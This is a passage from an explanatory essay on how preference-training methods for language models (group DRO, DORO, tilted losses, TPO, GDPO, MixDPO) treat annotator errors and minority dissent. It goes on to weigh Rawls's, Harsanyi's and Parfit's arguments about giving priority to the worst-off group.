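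Adebayo and colleagues also found that high loss is a poor guide to which labels harm a group. Ranking training labels by their estimated effect on a group's calibration was 10–40% better than loss-based methods at finding the examples that mattered.

The opposite strategy, repeating high-loss examples without knowing the groups, isn't reliable either. Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong several times. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 67.8%, but made almost no difference on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CelebA it did worse than average-loss training (75.6% against 79.7%), although its results varied widely between runs.

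Discarding data may sometimes be harmless. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) removed 20% of the training images from ImageNet. Accuracy stayed nearly the same in all 1,000 classes, with a very small drop in those that were already hardest.

But their standard method removes the *easy* images, so this wasn't a test of favouring easy examples. They also ensured that each class kept at least half the images it would have had if all classes had shrunk equally. When they removed hard images instead, the model did worse on unfamiliar images, measured on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images where a model trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2%.

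| Share of ImageNet removed | Accuracy after removing easy images | Accuracy after removing hard images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 49.8% |

Without the minimum for each class, pruning in either direction made the class sizes more unequal, because some classes consist almost entirely of easy images and others of hard ones. A filter that keeps easy pairs could likewise shrink an annotator group's share of the data if most of that group's pairs had a high loss. Setting a minimum for each group would be a simple safeguard, but the developer would need to know which group each annotator belongs to.

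Sorscher and colleagues also offer a theory, which predicts that keeping easy examples works better when data is scarce relative to the size of the model, and keeping hard ones when data is plentiful. Their experiments on small images confirmed this. Preference datasets are small, which may be one reason easy pairs often help. However, the theory doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the hard pairs, since the same dataset is smaller relative to a larger model. It also assumes that every label is correct, so it can't predict what happens when hard examples come from people who disagree.

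### When the group labels are wrong

Methods that protect groups depend on correct records of who belongs to them. People may hide their religion or politics in a survey, and developers sometimes guess a group from a postcode or a name. Wang, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of errors in these records in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020). They used a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year from 48,842 census records. The model had to identify roughly the same share of the high earners in each of three racial groups.

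With correct group labels, this requirement raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. The researchers then reassigned between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. The model still met the requirement for the recorded groups, but the more labels they reassigned, the more it violated the requirement for the real groups. Data on 30,000 credit card customers, grouped by education, showed the same pattern.

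Wang and colleagues prove that if the recorded group sizes are right and 10% of a group's members have the wrong label, the real violation can exceed the permitted one by at most 10 percentage points. They also built two robust versions that allow for wrong labels. Both met the requirement for the real groups on average at every noise level, but made more prediction errors.

These experiments concern limits on error rates, not group DRO, but the effect on group DRO can be worked out for the 80/20 pair. Suppose that a fixed share of each camp has the other camp's label by mistake. Group DRO then leads to these values of $p$, the model's probability that A is preferred:

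| Wrong group labels | $p$ under group DRO |
| --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 |

Errors in the camp labels make no difference up to a rate of 20%, because at least half the people recorded as camp B really do prefer B. Above 20%, most people recorded as camp B prefer A, so the extra weight increasingly goes to the majority's preference. At 50%, the labels are random, and group DRO gives the same result as uniform weighting.

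The tolerance equals the minority's share of the annotators. A minority of 20% keeps its full protection until 20% of the labels are wrong, while one of 5% starts to lose it when 5% are wrong. The smallest groups therefore need the most accurate records. The result fits a brief remark by Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO can still work well with imperfectly specified groups.

Inferring groups from a model's behaviour is hard for the same reason. Delzer and Bender tried to recover group labels by clustering maps of the image regions a classifier relied on. The method had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Some of the successful clusterings took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubted whether someone who didn't already know what to look for could reproduce them.

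## Discounting errors and protecting groups in the same training run

Errors in the preference labels cause a different problem from wrong group labels. Mistaken labels tend to have high losses, so worst-case training gives them extra weight. A developer who wants to protect a badly served group therefore has a reason to discount errors in the same run, but the labels of sincere dissenters also have high losses.

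### Skipping the hardest examples

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied worst-case training without group labels. One version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. If $\alpha$ equals the smallest group's share of the data, no group's loss can exceed this average. The other is the method Hashimoto and colleagues proposed.

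They first tried both on COMPAS, using 5,049 training records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. Both versions were less accurate than average-loss training, overall and for the worst of four groups defined by race or sex, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, repeating this until they had removed 1,000 records. After that, both versions became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, both versions performed poorly and became unstable again, while average-loss training hardly changed.

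The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the first test that errors cause the problem. The first test removed a fifth of the data, and some of those records may have accurately described unusual people.

DORO makes the removal part of training. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. Calculate every example's loss and sort the examples by it.
2. Skip the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
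3. Apply the worst-case objective to the rest. For CVaR, this means averaging the worst $\alpha$ of what remains.
4. Update the model, then draw a new batch.

A skipped example stays in the dataset and can count later if its loss falls. The table gives test accuracy for the worst group.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
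| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CivilComments, CVaR alone did no better than average-loss training, and skipping the hardest comments added about four points. The confidence intervals are two to four points either way, so the size of that gain is uncertain. DORO also had an extra setting to tune. It trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the settings and the final model. When they chose the CelebA model by average accuracy instead, DORO's worst-group accuracy fell to 45.4%, against 45.8% for average-loss training, so the benefit depended on having group labels for validation.

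The fraction skipped, $\varepsilon$, matters a great deal. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$ and fell at larger values. The best CivilComments run used $\varepsilon = 1\%$, which means skipping one comment per batch of 128. The smallest listed group, toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam, makes up 0.4% of the data, or about one comment in every two batches. The algorithm could therefore have skipped that whole group. Since worst-group accuracy rose, it probably skipped mostly other comments, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

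We can use the formula to work out the effect on a contested pair by treating the 80/20 pair as the whole dataset and setting $\alpha$ to 20%, the minority's share. As before, $p$ is the model's probability that A is preferred.

| Share of labels skipped | $p$ under CVaR with DORO |
| --- | --- |
| 0–11% | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.71 |
| 18% | 0.88 |
| 20% or more | approaches 1 |

Uniform weighting gives 0.80, as does skipping about 17% of the labels. Skipping a larger share favours the majority more than uniform weighting does. Whether the method protects the minority or erases its influence therefore depends on the share skipped, which the developer has to guess.

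Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this ambiguity entirely. As a numerical illustration of their construction, model X has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 20 on the remaining 1%, while model Y has a loss of 1 on everything. Over the worst 10% of examples, X averages 2 and Y averages 1, so Y is better if the 1% represents real people. If the 1% is corrupted records, X is better because its loss on all the real people is 0. The training data are identical in both cases, so only outside information about the 1% can determine which model is better.

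In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that corrupted training data and population changes need separate assumptions, because the corruption happens before a model is chosen and the population changes afterwards. They also warn that objectives like CVaR give extreme points more weight. For a class of linear models, they prove an error bound that grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% halves the bound. The proof doesn't cover language models, and it requires an assumption about how much of the data is corrupt.

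### Tilting in opposite directions

With group labels, a developer can discount hard examples separately inside each group, so that a small group doesn't have to compete with the rest of the dataset. Li and colleagues did this by applying their tilted loss twice. The inner tilt $\tau$ combines the losses within group $g$, which has $N_g$ of the $N$ examples, and the outer tilt $t$ combines the groups:

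$$R_g = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau \ell_i}\Big), \qquad J = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,e^{tR_g}\Big)$$

Each example's weight in the gradient is then proportional to $e^{\tau\ell_i}\,e^{(t-\tau)R_g}$. With a negative $\tau$ and a positive $t$, an example loses weight if its own loss is high but gains weight if its group's loss is high.

They tested this on HIV-1, a biochemical dataset with two classes. The groups were the classes, not groups of people. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class and reshuffled 30% of the labels at random. The robust baseline is an earlier distributionally robust method with no protection against errors. The figures are accuracy on the rare class.

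| Method | Clean labels | 30% reshuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform weighting | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Robust baseline | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Two-level tilting ($\tau = -2$, $t = 50$) | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The robust baseline helped the rare class when the labels were clean but did very poorly on it when they were noisy. Reshuffling 30% of the labels also affects small classes more than that figure suggests. If the reshuffled labels are only exchanged among examples, about 29% of the "rare" labels end up on common examples, but only 1.4% of the "common" labels end up on rare ones. Two-level tilting also had the best overall accuracy on the noisy data (0.90, against 0.83 for uniform weighting).

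For preferences, the result depends on where the dissenters are. The next table compares group DRO alone with group DRO plus an inner tilt of $-2$, using the 80/20 pair and the four sources of dissent considered earlier. Both methods start from an untrained model.

| Source of the labels for B | Group DRO | Group DRO with $\tau = -2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate group, not named in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
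| A fifth of every group | 0.80 | approaches 1 |
| 10% of one group and 30% of another of equal size | 0.70 | approaches 1 |
| A careless group that picks at random (40% of labels) | 0.50 | approaches 1 |

The inner tilt fixes the last case, where a careless group had cancelled everyone else's unanimous preference. It also does not discount a minority whose members agree and are recorded as their own group. But in the middle two rows it removes the dissenters completely. The DICES and PRISM data show that people with the same demographics often disagree, so most real dissent probably resembles the middle rows more than the first.

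### Tilting against annotators

The inner tilt acts on single labels. Li and colleagues also applied a negative tilt to whole annotators, which gives less weight to all of an annotator's labels when their average loss is high. In their simulation, 100 annotators labelled small photographs; 20 were always right and 80 answered at random. With a tilt of $-2$, the classifier reached 82.5% accuracy, about the same as when it was trained only on labels from the 20 accurate annotators.

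With preference data, though, the same formula can work against people who hold a consistent minority view. Suppose a model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.80 on every pair. With a tilt of $-2$, annotators would get these weights:

| Annotator | Average loss | Weight relative to a majority annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always agrees with the majority | 0.223 | 1 |
| Disagrees on a tenth of pairs | 0.362 | 0.76 |
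| Picks at random | 0.916 | 0.25 |
| Always disagrees | 1.609 | 0.06 |

An annotator who always disagrees with the majority gets a quarter of the weight of one who labels pairs without reading the responses. Few people disagree that often, and someone who disagrees on a tenth of pairs keeps most of their influence. The gaps in weight widen as training continues and the model moves further toward the majority.

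Another experiment included an annotator of this kind. Four simulated annotators mislabelled between none and all of their images at random, and a fifth always gave a wrong label. Li and colleagues treat the fifth as an adversary, and their method nearly matched training on all the clean data. That was the right outcome for images. But when there are only two responses to choose from, an annotator who is always "wrong" by the majority's standard always prefers the other response. The method's calculations are the same whether that person is a saboteur or a member of a religious minority.

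A negative tilt doesn't reliably favour the correct labels either. In a toy problem where the bad examples followed their own pattern, the tilted model had a high error on the clean data once 40% of the examples were bad. The method favours whatever pattern the model fits best, which is usually the majority's but may not be the correct one.

### How errors crowd out the minority

Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, look for minority examples among the points that a first model misclassifies. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that this approach can fail badly when some labels are wrong.

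Suppose the first model misclassifies every example from a minority that makes up 5% of the dataset, and classifies the other 95% correctly. If 10% of all labels are then flipped, the misclassified set consists of mislabelled majority examples (9.5% of the dataset) and correctly labelled minority examples (4.5%). About two-thirds of the set is therefore mislabelled. With a minority of 1%, the share rises to 92%.

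Stromberg and colleagues tested two such methods, which retrain only a model's last layer. SELF retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest loss, and RAD gives all misclassified examples extra weight. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Downsampling, which discards data to balance the groups, used correct group labels.

| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
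| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% |
| Downsampling with group labels | 92.3% | 89.5% | 78.1% |

SELF fails first because the examples with the highest loss are the most likely to be mislabeled. Group labels help because they identify the minority without relying on the model's mistakes. A loss function that resists label errors doesn't solve the problem for SELF and RAD, since an example still counts as misclassified when the model predicts the correct label despite a wrong one in the data.

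To fix this, they first clean the labels by giving each example the majority label among its nearest neighbours, which are the examples whose internal representations in the model are most similar to its own. With 30% of labels wrong, this kept RAD at 86.9% on Waterbirds. The method works because images of the same class form tight clusters, so most neighbours have the right label even when many labels are wrong.

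For preference data, this remedy would be worse than dropping the hard pairs. When many people label the same pair, the model represents all their labels at the same point, so if 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, the remedy would change the B labels to A, as in a majority vote.

### Robustness at three levels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of protection in one DPO loss. At the group level, the weights favour groups with a high loss but may move only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the data. If the limit is 0.2, a group with 10% of the pairs can reach 30% of the weight but no more, which also limits how far a careless group can take over. At the prompt level, training makes small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, in the direction that raises the loss most. At the preference level, the method assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the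 labels might flip, which turns the loss on a pair into

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

The added penalty stops the margin from growing without limit. On a unanimous pair, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.05$, this is 2.94, and the model predicts the annotators' choice with 95% probability.

Unlike the other responses to errors, this one lowers the influence of pairs the model already ranks correctly and leaves misranked pairs alone. On the 80/20 pair, it gives $p = 0.8(1-\rho)$, or 0.76 with $\rho = 0.05$, which is slightly closer to the minority's view. However, it can't remove errors. If the 20% had all misclicked, the best $p$ would be 1, and the penalty would move the model away from it. Jian and Yang class both noisy labels and differing preferences as "preference-level" shift, and the formula treats them identically.

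The researchers also compared Dr. DPO, which discounts high-loss pairs, with group weights alone, which they say is equivalent to group-robust DPO. The groups are six clusters of similar prompts and responses, and reward functions supplied the labels. The table shows how often small models ranked pairs correctly in the worst cluster. In the "shifted" test, the researchers changed the mix of clusters, the wording of prompts and the preferences.

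| Method | Qwen, no shift | Qwen, shifted | Llama, no shift | Llama, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.4% | 86.2% | 82.6% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.4% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| Group weights only | 77.3% | 76.1% | 87.0% | 82.9% |

Group weights barely changed the result in either direction. Dr. DPO helped the worst cluster in one case and hurt it in the other three, most of all with Llama. With Qwen, the full method scored 85.1% and 79.9%, but changing the prompts alone reached 83.8% and 79.7%, so most of the gain came from the prompts, not the group weights. These results don't cover demographic minorities, because clusters of text don't disagree with one another about the same pair.

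In a separate test with deliberately flipped training labels, the best defence depended on the kind of error. A method designed for random flips did best when the flips were random. When the flips targeted the pairs with the widest quality gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO at higher ones.

### Training on the disagreements

The opposite of dropping hard pairs is to train only on them. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM, from Chile to New Zealand. They start with a "global" reward model trained on general preference data. They reason that a pair adds little information about Chile if this model already agrees with the Chilean participant's choice, so they keep only the pairs on which the two disagree.

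They then discount the strongest disagreements. If the global model gives the participant's choice a 40% chance, the pair has a weight of 0.67. At 10% the weight is 0.11, and at 1% it is 0.01. Pairs where the global model was nearly indifferent count most. One reason they give is that an annotator who contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to have made a mistake.

The results for one of the two starting models, averaged over the seven countries, show why both steps were necessary. "Contradicting pairs" are test pairs on which the participant disagreed with the global model.

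| Training | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, contradicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Contradicting pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicting pairs, strong ones discounted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on disagreements made the model disagree too often. It learned many of the distinctive choices but got most other pairs wrong, because the training data no longer included the preferences participants shared with everyone else. Discounting the strong disagreements fixed this. The choice of pairs mattered, since a random selection of the same size did worse (60.3% against 63.7% in a separate comparison).

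The tuned version looks best overall, but on contradicting pairs it scores only 1.3 points higher than ordinary training on all the country's data. The untuned version scores 0.7 points lower overall but 12 points higher on those pairs, so a developer who wants the model to reflect a country's distinctive views might prefer it. Oh and colleagues caution that a high score on contradicting pairs isn't always good, since some of them are errors or reflect views a developer may not want to reproduce. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so nobody can check which pairs are errors and which reflect real views.

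The gains are also small and uncertain. With Tülu 3, a larger and newer starting model, filtering and discounting together scored 61.4%, below the 62.9% from ordinary training. Each country's test set contains about 15% of its participants, so a country with 40 participants would have about six in the test set.

### Learning the split instead of a winner

The methods so far still train toward one answer per pair. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, try to reproduce the whole distribution of opinions in a group. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model first write a short statement of belief, such as "somewhat good job", and then a response that expresses it. Training has two parts:

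- A calibration loss moves the probabilities of the beliefs toward a target, usually the shares of people who hold them.
- A DPO loss compares two responses given a stated belief, and prefers the one that fits it.

The second part removes the conflict in the data. "The EU has done badly on climate" and "the EU has done well" are conflicting answers to the same question, but each is clearly preferred once the belief is known. This has the same effect as naming the group in the prompt, except that the model supplies the missing information itself.

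Yao and colleagues found that during ordinary DPO, margins rose for the most common beliefs and became increasingly negative for the least common. They attribute this to opposing losses cancelling out. But a single margin can't be positive for both sides, and when the labels on a pair split 80/20, even perfect training gives the minority's labels a margin of −1.39. Both margins rose under GDPO, as one would expect when the two sides no longer share a margin.

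The main test used dialogues that GPT-3.5 generated from GlobalOpinionQA's survey questions. The table shows how far Pythia-2.8B's answers were from each country's survey answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

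DPO nearly tripled the distance that supervised fine-tuning had reached, and GDPO roughly halved it for the United States. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training, unlike Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of models before and after alignment. It also directly supports the earlier calculation that DPO drives out minority answers even without extra emphasis on easy pairs.

The match is better for the stated beliefs than for the responses. For the United States, GPT-4o judged that the response contained the stated belief only 58% of the time, compared with 47% for DPO. A user who reads only the response may therefore see a different mix of opinions from the one the calibration produced.

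GDPO doesn't separate errors from dissent either. It trains the model to match the distribution of labels, so if 20% of the labels are misclicks for B, the model is trained to express B 20% of the time. A developer can set the target by hand, but then has to decide how common each view should be. The method also needs a separate model for each group and data that state people's beliefs, which few preference datasets include. It suits survey questions and film reviews, the two cases Yao and colleagues tested, better than a choice between a long answer and a short one.

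### Letting preference strength vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, address a different omission, that DPO treats all preferences as equally strong. (Their method shares its name with the unrelated one by Pang and colleagues, which switches difficult pairs to supervised fine-tuning.) They replace the fixed $\beta$ in the DPO loss with a random one, and average over it:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

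Here $\Delta$ is the bracketed log-ratio in the margin formula, so $m = \beta\Delta$ in ordinary DPO. A person with a large $\beta$ reliably chooses the response with the higher reward, while one with a small $\beta$ barely distinguishes the two. Training fits the distribution of $\beta$ together with the model and uses no demographic labels.

They say the method reduces the influence of ambiguous or weakly held preferences and preserves strong ones, but the data record only which response people chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. A pair misranked by 20 ($\Delta = -20$) then has 60% of the weight it would have in DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and one misranked by 40 has 47%. A correctly ranked pair at $\Delta = 20$ keeps 83%. In effect, the loss treats a surprising choice as a weakly held preference, so it discounts a dissenter who cares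 strongly as much as one who hardly cares. This makes it a mild form of easy-pair emphasis, somewhat stronger than FocalPO on these pairs.

On the 80/20 pair, the model still predicts an 80% chance of A. But with these two values of $\beta$, it has to shift the odds by a factor of about 6.6 million instead of 1.05 million to do so, which makes the minority's response even rarer.

The experiments are more encouraging than this suggests. On PRISM, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Pythia-2.8B beat its fine-tuned starting point 51.1% of the time after DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% after MixDPO, depending on the distribution used for $\beta$. Imai and colleagues also found that the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses was larger under MixDPO than under DPO across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. This is one of the few results by annotator group for any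 method that discounts hard pairs, and it is evidence against the worry that such discounting must harm small groups.

The evidence isn't conclusive. A model that moves further from its starting point can widen the average gap without ranking more pairs correctly, and a group's average can rise while its dissenters do worse. The gains also varied. With Llama-3.2-1B, the PRISM win rate rose by only about three points, and on Anthropic's comparison data the version that did best on PRISM fell from 71.6% to 54.9%.

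Imai and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their model. Because $\beta$ is always positive, people in the model can differ in how strongly they respond to a shared idea of quality, but not in what they consider good. The economic models that Imai and colleagues build on can also use distributions with negative values, which would let some people prefer exactly what others reject.

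## Whether the worst-off group should have priority

One model can't satisfy two groups that want opposite responses to the same prompt. The weights help determine which group loses, so choosing them is partly a moral decision. The main argument for group DRO is that the worst-off deserve priority, while the argument for emphasising easy pairs is that agreement among annotators is a sign they are right. Both approaches can conflict with the idea that everyone's preferences should count equally.

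### Rawls's case for the least advantaged

The best-known argument for priority comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Principles for a society's main institutions are fair if free and equal people would agree to them without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls calls this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance.
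2. People in that position want to protect their own prospects. They have no reason to accept a lasting loss just because others would gain more in total.
3. They would therefore reject the rule of maximising total well-being. They would choose equal basic rights, and would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, particularly the least advantaged.

The rule about inequalities is known as the difference principle. Like group DRO, it resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The difference principle and group DRO both compare options by how the worst-off fare under each, and both accept a large gap if closing it wouldn't help those at the bottom.

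But the difference principle supports group DRO only if, among other things, groups with a high loss also have poor prospects in life. Rawls ranks people by their prospects under their society's main institutions, while group DRO ranks groups by their average loss on labelled pairs. Well-paid engineers who like unusually terse answers could have the highest loss and still be well off by Rawls's standard. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) also distinguishes groups for which a system performs badly from groups with a history of disadvantage.

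Lowering a group's loss would also have to improve its members' lives. It often won't if the members disagree with one another or labelled carelessly.

For the principle to apply, AI models must also be part of what Rawls calls the basic structure, which includes the constitution, markets and the family. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, scholars disagree about whether private companies are part of it. Some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, while others judge by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives.

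Equal basic rights take precedence over the difference principle, so a gain for the least advantaged can't justify violating those rights. Group DRO has no such constraint, so a developer would have to add one.

The Rawlsian case is most plausible for an assistant that people depend on for something important, such as applying for benefits or understanding a diagnosis. But in that case a developer could measure how often each group gets usable help, which is closer to what Rawls cares about than training loss is.

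### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil of ignorance but not Rawls's conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argues that people behind the veil should maximise their expected well-being, taking account of how likely each outcome is. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

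Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with treatment. The difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more. Harsanyi objects more generally that the principle puts the smallest interest of the worst-off person above the greatest interests of everyone else.

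Group DRO has the same property. Suppose a developer can choose between two models for ten groups of equal size:

| | Loss of nine groups | Loss of the tenth group | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.339 |
| Model Y | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.681 |

Group DRO prefers model Y. Nine groups lose nearly everything the model had learned about their preferences, and the tenth gains 0.005.

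Rawls can partly answer the antibiotic example, because the difference principle governs institutions, not a doctor's single decision. This answer also weakens the case for group DRO, since setting the weights for a training run is more like a single organisation's decision than like writing a constitution. Rawls later added that the argument for the difference principle doesn't depend on using maximin for uncertain choices. If so, the job example doesn't count against the principle, but the antibiotic example still does.

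Harsanyi concedes that his utilitarianism and Rawls's theory would usually recommend similar policies. The same may be true of training methods when groups' preferences are compatible. In Sagawa and colleagues' classification experiments, for example, group DRO with early stopping reduced average accuracy only slightly. Harsanyi's objection matters more on contested pairs, where one group can gain only if another loses.

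### Priority that large gains can outweigh

One can reject maximin without maximising the sum of well-being. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but points out that this sum is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described one alternative, the Priority View, in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike maximin, it allows a large enough benefit to better-off people to outweigh a small one to the worst-off.

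Parfit starts with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child special treatment, while moving to a suburb would let the healthy child flourish, and the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Parfit represents such a choice with numbers for how well off two people would be, 20 and 10 in one outcome and 25 and 9 in the other. The next table applies four rules to these numbers.

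| Rule | Levels 20 and 10 | Levels 25 and 9 | Better outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest level (maximin) | 10 | 9 | 20 and 10 |
| Sum | 30 | 34 | 25 and 9 |
| Sum of square roots | 7.63 | 8.00 | 25 and 9 |
| Sum of −1/level | −0.150 | −0.151 | 20 and 10 |

The last two rules both give priority to the worse-off person, but they give different results because one gives more priority. Parfit says the priority view doesn't specify how much priority is right, so people have to use their judgement.

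With groups of equal size, tilting the group losses in preference training means minimising the sum of $e^{tL_g}$. Reducing a group's loss then counts for more when that loss is high, but a large gain for other groups can still outweigh it. In the example with ten groups, model X does better on the tilted objective until $t$ exceeds about 250. Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise that mixes the average loss with the highest one, and X also does better on that objective unless more than 98.5% of the weight is on the highest loss. A developer can therefore give substantial priority to the worst-off group without accepting Harsanyi's extreme trade-offs.

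Applying the Priority View requires knowing how well off each person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude, since people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. A group's loss doesn't measure well-being, and preference comparisons alone can't show where zero reward lies for each group. A developer applying the view would need other evidence, such as how often users in each group complete the task they came for.

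### Levelling down

A different objection, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection, applies to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it wouldn't help anyone who is already blind. The Priority View avoids this objection because making better-off people worse off benefits nobody.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that some machine learning developers satisfy fairness measures by making a system worse for the group it serves best. They can do this because many of these measures require similar performance for every group. For example, a cancer screening system could reach equal detection rates by missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other.

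They criticize such parity measures and treat maximin separately. Group DRO never counts harm to a better-served group as an improvement, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But group DRO doesn't always penalize that harm. If nine groups had a loss of 0.30 under model X and 0.68 under model Y, and the tenth had a loss of 0.69 under both, group DRO would rate the two models equally. Training could then discard what the model has learned about the nine groups without helping the tenth.

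Rawls's theory has a rule for breaking such ties. In the version Harsanyi describes, if the worst-off person does equally well under two arrangements, the choice depends on the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. In training, giving the average loss even a small weight would also break the tie.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards instead of equal performance. For example, a screening system might have to detect at least a set share of cancers in every group. For preferences, a developer could require the model to predict at least, say, 65% of each group's choices correctly, then minimise the average loss among models that meet this standard. Groups above the minimum would no longer have to give up large benefits for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. But no model could meet this standard on pairs where two groups want opposite responses and the prompt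 doesn't reveal who is asking.

### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi predicted different choices behind the veil, and experiments can test which prediction is closer to what people choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some with more trees than others, and earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the fields with more trees. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

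The table shows how much choosing behind the veil multiplied the odds of telling the assistant to help the most disadvantaged.

| Version | Participants recruited | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic task | 239 | 9.3 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

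Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted. The researchers later gave each participant a new field and asked what they would choose for another round. In the larger repeat of the experiment, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants didn't actually lose anything by repeating their choice.

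Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness influenced these choices more than fear of risk did. In the basic task, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally talk about fairness. In the version with neutral labels, people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than people who were not, but the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The phrase "most disadvantaged" in the other versions may have encouraged people to help.

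The experiment is better evidence about sharing an AI system's help than about weighting preferences. All the participants wanted more trees, so they agreed about what a benefit was, whereas annotators may disagree about which response is better. Everyone in the basic task lived in the UK. Participants had only two options. The rule the paper calls prioritarian was meant to raise the lowest harvest, which is closer to maximin than to Parfit's view. Some earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments found support for a mixed rule that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the total. This resembles the minimum standards that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend.

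### When agreement is evidence

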